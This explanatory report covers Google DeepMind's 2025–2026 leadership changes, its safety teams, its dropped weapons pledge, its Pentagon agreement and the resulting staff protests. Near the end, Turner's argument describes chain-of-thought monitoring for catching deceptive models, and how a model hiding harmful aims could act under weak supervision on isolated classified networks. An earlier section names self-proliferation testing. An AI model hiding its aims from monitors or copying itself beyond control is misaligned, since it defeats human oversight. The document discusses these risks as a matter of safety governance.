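# Google DeepMind's leadership and structural changes of 2025 and 2026, and what they say about its safety priorities

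## Google DeepMind and its safety teams before 2025

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds the Gemini models, the general-purpose systems behind Google's chatbot and many features of its other products. It also does scientific research, best known for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Google created the laboratory in April 2023 by merging the London company DeepMind with Google Brain, a team in Google's research division.

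On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind since its creation, was handing its daily running to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Three weeks later, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was about to move a team of roughly 90 people, who look for risks in its models, from the laboratory to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. It also reported that people inside the company worried the team would lose some of its independence. Judging either change requires knowing how the laboratory was formed and who did which kind of safety work before the changes began.

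### From a London company to Google's main laboratory

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy with degrees in computer science and neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build general AI, which many people then considered science fiction, as Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind*.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The company had so little public presence that AFP (2014), in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, based its description of the business on a one-page website, where DeepMind offered "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". Google did not disclose the price. AFP cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, while City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* put it at £400 million, or about $650 million at that month's exchange rate. City A.M. also reported that DeepMind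 would stay in London and report to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, and above him to Alan Eustace, a senior vice president. The founders then spent years negotiating with Google over how independent DeepMind would be.

Google already had its own AI group, Google Brain, which Dean had co-founded. Its researchers helped invent the Transformer, the neural-network design used in nearly all of today's language models. Google Brain and DeepMind worked in parallel under the same owner for nine years.

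Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged Google Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Hassabis told staff that building general AI required more speed and simpler decisions. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. *Google DeepMind*, the note to employees from Pichai and Hassabis, promised faster progress and safer systems from the same unit. It did not say which aim would give way if the two conflicted.

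With the merger, Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both the new laboratory and Google Research, the division that Brain had left. Kavukcuoglu took charge of a new scientific board that would oversee the laboratory's research, and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain, now reported to him. Kavukcuoglu therefore held much of the authority over research three years before he began running the whole laboratory day to day.

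Two further steps in 2024 made Google DeepMind larger and brought it closer to Google's products. In April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving all the Google Research teams that built models into the laboratory, so that product divisions would have one place to go for a model. On 17 October, he moved in the Gemini app team, led by Sissie Hsiao. The app is Google's consumer chatbot and competes directly with ChatGPT. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) said he expected the move to improve feedback between the teams, get new models into the app faster, and help with post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant.

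After the October move, Google DeepMind ran a mass-market product as well as supplying models to other parts of Google. Hassabis, who was responsible for testing the models, also became responsible for getting them to the public quickly.

### The people and their posts at the start of 2025

| Person | Post at the start of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google and Alphabet |
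| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google, working with Google DeepMind and Google Research |
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer of Google DeepMind |
| Kent Walker | President of global affairs at Google and Alphabet |

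Later press reports often give Kavukcuoglu's two titles together. For instance, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, called him both chief technology officer and chief AI architect. He gained the second title only in 2025.

### What the safety teams worry about

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. One example is Gemini 2.0, which Google was releasing in stages at the start of 2025.

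*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Google (2025) used a nearly identical definition when it introduced a paper on AGI safety that April, and wrote that such a system could arrive "within the coming years". AlphaFold is not AGI because it does only one task, although no human can match it at that task. A single system that could debug a bank's software and plan a chemist's experiments as well as the staff who do that work would come much closer.

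*Catastrophic risk* is the risk that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, through misuse or by acting against human intentions. One example is what Google calls self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps itself running there. Its developers might then be unable to switch it off. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists self-proliferation among the risks for which the company tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with offensive cybersecurity, persuasion and harm to children. The company's tests therefore seem to extend well beyond catastrophic risks.

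*CBRN risk* is the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The usual worry is that an untrained person could get step-by-step help in growing a dangerous virus. Specialised scientific models also carry this risk. While developing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts, including virologists and national-security specialists, on its benefits and dangers. A council of senior staff then reviewed the safety assessment of AlphaFold 3, a model released in May 2024.

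### Who did the safety work

People at Google used the word "safety" for several quite different jobs, and those jobs were not all in the same part of the company.

Google DeepMind conducted technical AGI safety research, which aims to keep highly capable AI systems aligned with human intentions and under human oversight. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described their group as the laboratory's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Legg was its executive sponsor. One of its larger projects was amplified oversight, which means giving a human supervisor enough help to judge an AI system's output as well as someone who understood all the reasons behind it. The researchers tried having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. When the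 judge lacked information that the debaters had, debate worked significantly worse than giving the judge that information directly. Other members of the team worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

The alignment and frontier safety groups were small, with between 30 and 50 people depending on where one drew the boundary, according to a reply in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Google DeepMind as a whole employed about 6,000 people in 2025. The team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023, however, and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. It belonged to a wider organisation under Anca Dragan, and the count excluded colleagues there who did safety training on the current Gemini models. In July 2026, a month before the reorganisation, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still described their team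 in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on existential risk.

At the start of 2025, more than one group at Google DeepMind worked on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The tests are meant to show whether a particular model could do serious harm, ideally before anyone outside the company has access to it. The Frontier Safety team, part of Shah's and Dragan's organisation, designed and ran such tests. It also led work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published rules for detecting dangerous capabilities and responding to them. The rules are based on critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards.

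Shah and colleagues agreed with critics that the framework contained no commitments, explaining that the science was young and good practice would have to change. "What we care about is whether the work is actually done," they wrote, citing tests on Gemini 1.5 that they thought sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. This was the team's assessment of its own work, but whether the work is done is a sensible standard for judging a company's safety arrangements.

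The other group was the responsibility team, which Google moved in 2026. It belonged to the part of the laboratory under Helen King, vice president for responsibility. By the time of the move, its roughly 90 specialists were assessing Gemini for risks including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article for the Russian technology site iXBT. The team also studied how Google's models affected their users, so its remit was broader than catastrophic risk. A headline about "the AI safety team" leaving the laboratory can therefore mislead readers who take it to mean Shah's researchers.

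King and Ibrahim chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. According to Google's report to the OECD (2025), the intergovernmental body that collects such reports from AI companies, the council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments while a model was in development, and later the results of further tests. Google wrote that the council's decisions "inform releases", which leaves unclear whether it could stop one. Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council concerned with extreme risks from future systems.

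Walker's global affairs division did most of the policy work for the whole company, dealing with governments and helping to shape AI rules. But Google DeepMind also had its own policy staff. Alexandra Belias (2024), its head of product policy and partnerships, presented the laboratory's approach to responsibility at an AI governance event in September 2024. Government officials who wanted to discuss frontier models could therefore meet people who worked alongside the researchers building them.

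Google's central Trust and Safety team, under vice president Laurie Richardson, was mainly responsible for stopping people from abusing products, such as by using a chatbot or an image generator to harass someone or produce illegal material. The team drew on decades of fighting abuse across Google's services to help set safeguards for models and the applications built on them, such as filters that block harmful answers. Google also had a Content Adversarial Red Team, which attacked products before launch to find their weak points and had run more than 150 such exercises by February 2025.

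Trust and Safety was part of global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, which covered an earlier round of moves in 2024. So by the start of 2025 Google already had one large safety operation in the same division as its lobbyists. The tests for catastrophic risk took place instead in the laboratory that built the models. This division of labour was still visible in February 2026, when Richardson and King (2026) jointly signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, one for Google's Trust and Safety team and the other for responsibility at Google DeepMind.

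### What a reporting line can show

Managers decide whom a team hires and how it spends its time, and they are usually the first to hear its bad news, so employees and outsiders pay attention when a safety team gets a new boss. The testers were not fully independent in early 2025 either, because Hassabis was in charge of both the people who tested Gemini and the people who had to ship it. Moving the testers out of the laboratory could free them from executives whose launches they might delay, but they could also lose early access to the models and the trust of the engineers who build them. A place in global affairs would put them under an executive whose job includes defending Google before governments. Nobody can tell from an organisation chart alone which of these effects will be stronger.

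Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety team, argued well before the reorganisation that working out what safety work to do is a smaller problem than carrying it out amid the competing constraints of a frontier AI company. He made the argument in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025. If he is right, it matters a great deal who can insist on a test and who can hold back a model when the result is bad. Some of that authority follows the reporting line, but some depends on rules and habits that can survive a change of manager, so it is unclear how much a change in reporting lines shows about a company's priorities.

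## The safeguards DeepMind sought from Google and what became of them

DeepMind's founders wanted protections that would hold whoever ran Google. When they sold the company, they asked for a promise about military use and a board with outside members, and they later asked for a separate legal structure for DeepMind. Google's employees won another safeguard in 2018, when Google published a list of things it would not build. By 2026 none of these constrained Google, and people who worried about how it used its AI had to rely on internal reviews and the judgement of senior managers.

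### The promise and the board

Turner (2026) writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on an explicit promise that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. Alex Turner is a party to the dispute, since he resigned from the laboratory's AI safety team over a military contract, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, also wrote that Hassabis had sold on this condition, and called the outcome a cautionary tale. After the sale, the people who had received the promise worked for Google. Outsiders could not hold Google to it either, because neither side published its wording.

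The founders also got Google to agree to a board that would oversee the ethics and safety of their work. They wanted it in place for when DeepMind's systems became too powerful for one company to decide alone how to use them. The board met once, in 2015, at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had invested about $8 million in DeepMind before the sale, he has said, to keep an eye on progress in AI. By the end of 2015 he had helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit, with several people who had worked at DeepMind. Some of those who moved thought a non-profit was a safer place to develop AI than a company owned by Alphabet.

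The board never met again. As its short life suggests, one difficulty with this kind of outside oversight is that the people who know enough about AI to supervise a laboratory are often the best placed to start a competing one.

### The negotiations over independence

Google reorganised itself in 2015 under a holding company, Alphabet, which left room for separate businesses such as the self-driving car unit that became Waymo. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of them. People who knew of the talks later said that Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, then its finance chief, opposed the idea because they thought AI was too important to Google's strategy and because Google was DeepMind's only customer. The second objection was hard to answer, since an independent DeepMind would have needed money from Google or someone else. Its British accounts for the five years to 2024 showed revenue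 of more than $7.8 billion, all of it from other parts of Alphabet.

At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google. According to Turner, the plan would have spun DeepMind out under a semi-independent board, so that Google's need for profit would not determine what happened to an AGI that DeepMind built. Pichai refused, and in 2021, after years of talks, DeepMind told its staff that there would be no separate structure.

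Several people familiar with the effort said Hassabis believed that only a DeepMind detached from Google's profit motive could develop AI responsibly. He was partly concerned about catastrophic risk, because a laboratory under pressure to earn money may release a system before anyone understands how it behaves. He also had other reasons. In a 2024 documentary he praised the original sale to Google because it had let DeepMind run independently in London, "not deal with products, do pure research". People who know him also say he saw himself as the scientist best placed to build AI safely.

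That last belief worried some of his rivals. Musk told OpenAI's leaders in a 2016 email that DeepMind wanted to build "one mind to rule the world". Separating from Google would have reduced the commercial pressure on DeepMind, but Musk was worried about Hassabis, and only a board with real powers over Hassabis could have addressed that worry.

Hassabis turned down a safeguard that OpenAI proposed around 2019. Over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive suggested that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two should then work together. People familiar with the offer said OpenAI wanted to keep both laboratories from cutting corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. The pact might well have failed, since each side would have had to tell its closest competitor about its biggest breakthrough. But unlike Google's later rules on weapons,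 it was aimed directly at the danger of a race to AGI.

Hassabis came to argue for influence from inside the company instead. Turner quotes him as saying that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to ...". He thought mutual trust and a part in decisions would be more effective. He had some grounds for this, since the 2015 board had achieved nothing, and Sam Altman had returned as OpenAI's chief executive within days of its non-profit board dismissing him in November 2023.

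Turner answers that an insider faces the same pressure in a crisis as a board member, but owns shares in the company, has friendships to protect and acts where nobody outside can see. He also notes that Hassabis came to favour influence from inside only after Pichai had turned down the board, which makes this view look at least partly like a way of accepting defeat. Still, Hassabis did gain influence by staying. The 2023 merger put him in charge of Google's main AI laboratory, which he could hardly have run from an independent company.

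Google has played down the episode. A spokesperson said in November 2025 that DeepMind had looked for the best structure to achieve its goals, and that this structure naturally changed over time. But executives can influence a company from inside only while they hold their jobs, and Hassabis gave up the daily running of the laboratory in August 2026.

### The AI Principles

The limits on military use arose separately, and more through Google's ordinary employees than through DeepMind's founders. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). Google let the contract lapse and published its AI Principles.

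A section of the principles headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In the same year Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion. Hassabis, Legg and Dean, and DeepMind as an organisation, also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without a human decision.

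Such a list is useful because it is easy to apply. An employee could check a proposed contract against it, and an executive who wanted the contract had to explain why it was not prohibited. But Google had written the list and could change it without asking anyone.

On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles that no longer contained the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote the post announcing them. The new principles call for human oversight, testing and safeguards, and for respect for international law and human rights. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google justified the change by citing global competition in AI and the need for companies and governments to work together on national security.

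Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner disputed this in the laboratory's discussion channel on his last day. He understood Google's test to be whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms, and he argued that a company that decides case by case has no principle at all. He is plainly right that the wording changed, because two prohibitions had disappeared. The evidence about Google's conduct is more mixed. Turner himself reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, and he concedes that its ethics review can have real force on some projects.

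A review of this sort works best when a contract's purpose is clear. A drone contract has an obvious military purpose, but the same general-purpose model can summarise supply records or help choose targets. Reviewers who do not know how it will be used cannot weigh the benefits against the harms.

### The Pentagon agreement

Google was technically able to serve classified customers well before it agreed to the Pentagon's terms. On 28 May 2025, its cloud division announced that the Defense Department had authorised two Google systems for secret-level work, and that customers could run Gemini at the secret and top-secret levels. One of the two systems was an appliance built to work without connecting to outside networks.

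A Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 gave AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Under those terms, the law and the government's interpretation of it determine which uses are acceptable, rather than the supplier. Turner objected that much of what worried him was already legal, including AI analysis of data collected on whole populations, because legislators had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind.

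Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a contract with the Pentagon that excluded autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop those limits by a Friday deadline, and Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that Friday and said the deal kept the limits Anthropic wanted. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

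Throughout March, senior managers at Google assured Turner that the leadership cared about these issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. On 27 April news broke that Google had signed. According to Turner, Google never announced the deal to its staff, and he learned of it late at night from a group chat. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks.

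The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. According to EconoTimes, citing the BBC, it also contains language restricting domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons, including target selection, and calling for appropriate human oversight and control. Turner says this language binds nobody because the key phrase is "should not", and he considers the terms weaker than OpenAI's. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he added that Google had accepted that it could not veto any particular use and had committed to modifying its safety filters at the government's request.

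Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Hassabis made the broader argument that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner replied that this was a false choice, because a company can supply missile defence while refusing to supply autonomous targeting.

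OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepted terms similar to Google's, so the agreement does not set Google apart from most of its rivals. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court, where a judge later described the designation as illegal retaliation. Google's agreement does show that the promise of 2014 and the pledge of 2018 made no visible difference when a powerful customer pressed the company.

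### A proposal that Google did not assess in time

In March 2026 Turner used vacation days to draft a 25-page framework to replace the lost prohibitions. Its contract language ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and profiling people who were not under specific investigation. The framework also provided for a seven-person review body to advise on government contracts, whose members Dean would appoint as chief scientist.

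Turner tried to make the body acceptable to the people who would dislike it. Google's cloud division would have two of the seven seats, and a review could delay a contract by at most ten days. Pichai could override the body's advice, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would then disclose the override. Turner was relying on embarrassment, since nobody below Pichai could have blocked a contract outright.

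Turner first took the idea to Dean over lunch on 17 March. Dean had just signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, the only Google executive to oppose the government so publicly, but he did not take up Turner's proposal that he lead the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff at the laboratory evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates. The subordinates liked the framework but told him he would not hear back for months, and Google signed within the month.

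This account comes only from Turner, who allows that there may have been a legitimate reason for the silence. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, in which case he wanted Google to refuse the deal. Even so, the episode is a fair test of the theory that taking part in decisions is enough to secure safeguards. Hassabis had the proposal and asked for an assessment, but the company completed the deal before he could have received one.

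### The staff letter, the union and the resignations

Hundreds of employees asked Pichai in an open letter to keep Google out of classified work. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counts more than 580 signatures, some from senior Google DeepMind researchers, and places the letter after the signing. Turner, who signed the letter, dates it to the weekend before the news broke and puts the number above 600. The employees argued that Google could keep its name out of serious harm only by turning down all classified work, because staff would have no way of knowing what it involved.

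Google kept the 2026 agreement, although in 2018 a petition with about seven times as many names had led it to abandon a contract. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) made the same comparison and linked it to a new tactic among London staff, who were trying to form a union.

Fortune (2026) explained that the 98 per cent vote to unionise at DeepMind took place only among people who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU). News reports often presented it as a vote by DeepMind's employees in general, but there had been no ballot of the whole staff. In early May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 people at the London office.

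The organisers' demands went beyond pay. They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, and CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) also listed an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics. The last demand was close to what DeepMind's founders had asked for in 2014, but this time it came from employees.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Its spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those are the standard subjects of collective bargaining in Britain, and none covers military contracts. The offer started a 20-working-day period for talks, which both sides could extend. If the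 talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

On 1 December 2026 the London staff, by then about 1,200 people, were still waiting to vote. Organisers interviewed for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) said that management's legal case had come to focus on the scope of bargaining. By their account, management argued that a union could negotiate over holidays and hours but not over which technologies its members worked on. If that argument succeeds, the staff could win their union and still have no formal say over the issue that led them to start it.

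Some employees left. Turner resigned in June and published his essay on 15 July. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security who worked for Google but not for Google DeepMind, also resigned. TechRadar took the headline of *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* from his letter to colleagues. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words", left Google DeepMind in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings.

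Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google's agreement became public. She used sick leave and holiday until her last day, 20 October. She also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many.

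Few people are known to have resigned over military work, in a laboratory of several thousand, and many more researchers left for rival companies for other reasons. It is unclear whether Dean left in August over military work. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information tied it to the Pentagon deal.

The number of public protests probably understates the unease, however, because speaking out carried a legal risk. Liguori published her employment contract, which barred her from disparaging the company for the rest of her life. In November, London employees complained that such terms stopped them from telling the public what they knew about AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already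 removed it from new contracts (Walker, 2026, *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life*). The older contracts remained in dispute.

### What this history shows about catastrophic risk

Most of the people who protested in 2026 were not objecting to catastrophic risk. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted Liguori with researchers at other companies who had quit for fear that AI would turn against humanity. Liguori objected to what her employer was already doing. One of the union's supporters similarly told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seemed more concerned about existential risk than about contracts with war departments.

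A company could sell targeting software to an army and still carefully test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Google published a revised Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, the same day that it dropped the weapons pledge. The rules written for catastrophic risk were getting longer, which counts against treating the end of the pledge as proof that catastrophic risk had become a lower priority.

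Only the early safeguards, the board and the semi-independent structure, concerned catastrophic risk. Both had failed by 2021, before ChatGPT existed and Google felt it was losing a race. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of a change of priorities in 2025 or 2026, but it does show that Google entered those years having never given anyone outside its own management the power to decide what should happen to a dangerous system.

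Turner sees one direct link between the Pentagon agreement and catastrophic risk. Current models write out their reasoning in a text called a chain of thought. A model with harmful aims would hide them in its answers but might reveal them in this text, so monitoring it is one of the main ways to catch deception, and the Frontier Safety Framework discusses the method. But classified systems run on networks cut off from Google's own, so Google's staff cannot read what the model writes there, and nobody will unless the military trains people to do it. A deceptive model would then have access to important decisions and infrastructure under weak supervision.

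Google's managers had reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning it would send requests to the model without receiving the model itself. Turner guesses that the requests go to servers inside the government's own isolated network. If so, the reassurance is true, but API access does not help with monitoring.

His argument is sound, but it applies only if the model is capable enough to do great damage and misaligned enough to try, which may not be the case. Google can still test for both before it hands a model over. The armed forces could also build up their own monitoring, as Turner hopes they will. The agreement removes one layer of protection in one setting, and how much that matters will depend on how capable the models running there become.

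The military history matters more as a precedent. Like the 2018 principles, the Frontier Safety Framework is a document that Google wrote, publishes and can change. Google dropped the principles' prohibitions on weapons after less than seven years, when competition and government demand both favored doing so. The pressures on the framework are different, since no customer is asking for a model that helps terrorists make a virus, and Google would suffer badly if one of its models did. The more likely threat is pressure to shorten tests, because every week that a test holds up an important release costs Google money.

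Hassabis, who had failed to get outside oversight of DeepMind from Google, appears to have drawn a similar conclusion about companies policing themselves. In 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he called for a standards body within the US government to govern every company that builds frontier models, including Google. He based the proposal on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

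## The transfer of daily control from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu

Kavukcuoglu took formal charge of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, but by several accounts he had already been running much of it for a year. During 2025 Google moved more product teams into the laboratory and gave him a second post reporting directly to Pichai, Google's chief executive. The August announcement removed Hassabis from the reporting line between the people who build Gemini and Pichai.

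### The appointments of 2025

On 9 January 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, announced that his team and the team behind the Gemini Developer API were joining Google DeepMind. AI Studio is a website where outside programmers try out Gemini, and the API lets their own software use it. Kilpatrick expected the move to "accelerate the research to developer pipeline", according to Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind*. Google had already moved its responsible AI teams there, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google’s DeepMind for faster progress*, and Pichai wanted the company to work faster in 2025 to close the gaps with its competitors.

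On 2 April 2025 Josh Woodward replaced Sissie Hsiao as head of the Gemini app. He also stayed in charge of Google Labs, which builds experimental products such as NotebookLM. Albergotti (2025), in *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*, quoted a memo in which Hassabis told staff the change would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app". At that point Hassabis was still the executive explaining to staff who would run Gemini's main product and why.

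On 11 June, Pichai made the more important appointment, naming Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, a new post with the rank of senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu, a former aerospace engineer, earned a doctorate at New York University under the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and joined DeepMind in 2012. He started its deep learning team and led work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from screen images, and WaveNet, which generates natural-sounding speech.

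Kavukcuoglu's new job was to get Google's models into its products faster. He had already been doing some of this informally, briefing product managers on what the models would soon be able to do so that they could plan ahead (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*). Investors were also waiting for returns on the $75 billion that Alphabet expected to spend that year on data centres and other capital projects.

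The post gave Kavukcuoglu two managers. He reported to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, according to Babu and Cai's report for Reuters. He could therefore take a question about Gemini in Google's products to Pichai without going through Hassabis.

Pichai also said in his memo that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California. He seems to have moved some months later, since *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times, dates the move to 2026.

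### Who was running Gemini before August 2026

*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that his departure from the top job had been at least a year in the making. They said he had been drifting away from the daily work on the Gemini models and on consumer AI, and passing more of it to Kavukcuoglu. The Information, a technology news site, argued that the August news did not mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had been running the laboratory day to day while Hassabis was its public face.

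Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who came out of retirement to work on AI, described a similar arrangement in June 2026, when he was asked at an industry event how he divided the work with the two men. Brin said that he liked to "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, sometimes disruptively, but that "Koray actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff". An engineer at the laboratory told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Another had never seen him walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

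Some of these accounts may come from the same few insiders, but Hassabis supported them in August, when he wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

If that is right, comparing the laboratory's safety work just before and just after 5 August is a poor way to find out whether new management changed its priorities. Any effect of Kavukcuoglu's management on Gemini would have begun gradually, probably in the second half of 2025, and would be hard to separate from the effects of other events that year.

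Formal authority still matters even when the person who holds it rarely uses it. Hassabis could leave the training schedule to Kavukcuoglu for months and still overrule him if they disagreed about whether a model was safe to release. In August, Hassabis gave up that power, or at least the management position that made it easiest to use.

### The announcement of 5 August 2026

According to two messages to staff that Pichai and Hassabis made public, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He remained head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind and kept his post as chief AI architect. Nobody took over the title of chief executive. Jeff Dean left Google the same day, which made Kavukcuoglu the only one of Gemini's joint leaders still at the company.

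| | Before 11 June 2025 | From 11 June 2025 | From 5 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kavukcuoglu reports to | Hassabis | Hassabis as chief technology officer, Pichai as chief AI architect | Pichai |
| Hassabis reports to | Pichai | Pichai | Not stated in the announcement |
| Head of the laboratory, including the Gemini app and developer teams | Hassabis | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu |

The middle column shows the formal lines, and some of them may have changed earlier in practice, as Nolan's engineer suggested.

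Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. The person who runs these teams would normally decide what to train next, who works on it and when it is finished. These decisions now start with Kavukcuoglu and go up to Pichai. "Frontier AI research" presumably includes technical AGI safety research, though neither message mentions the safety researchers or whom they report to.

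Kavukcuoglu also holds two jobs that could conflict. As head of the laboratory, he is responsible for building models that are safe to release, while Pichai created his other post, as architect, to get models into products with "faster iteration". Hassabis faced a similar conflict after the Gemini app joined the laboratory in 2024. But between June 2025 and August 2026 the two men shared these responsibilities. Kavukcuoglu pushed for products as architect, and Hassabis was above him as chief executive of the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu now reports only to Pichai, who has to weigh safety against the business of the whole company.

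### What the chair can do

The powers Hassabis is known to keep are mostly advisory. He said he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu, Woodward and the lab's other leaders. Pichai said the advice would cover both models and research. A spokesperson said Hassabis would study the effects of AGI on society and have few direct reports, Cai reported in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, a Reuters story published that day.

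An executive with few direct reports cannot move fifty researchers onto a safety problem or order a product team to wait, but he can try to persuade the people who have that power. Hassabis is well placed to do so because he has worked with Kavukcuoglu for more than 13 years, has regular access to Pichai and won a Nobel Prize for his work at the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu might find it awkward to release a model that Hassabis had told him was dangerous, especially if Hassabis were willing to say so in public.

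The title of chair suggests more authority than Hassabis appears to have. In an independent company, the chair usually leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. But Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and its head answers to Pichai. Neither message mentioned a board for Hassabis to lead.

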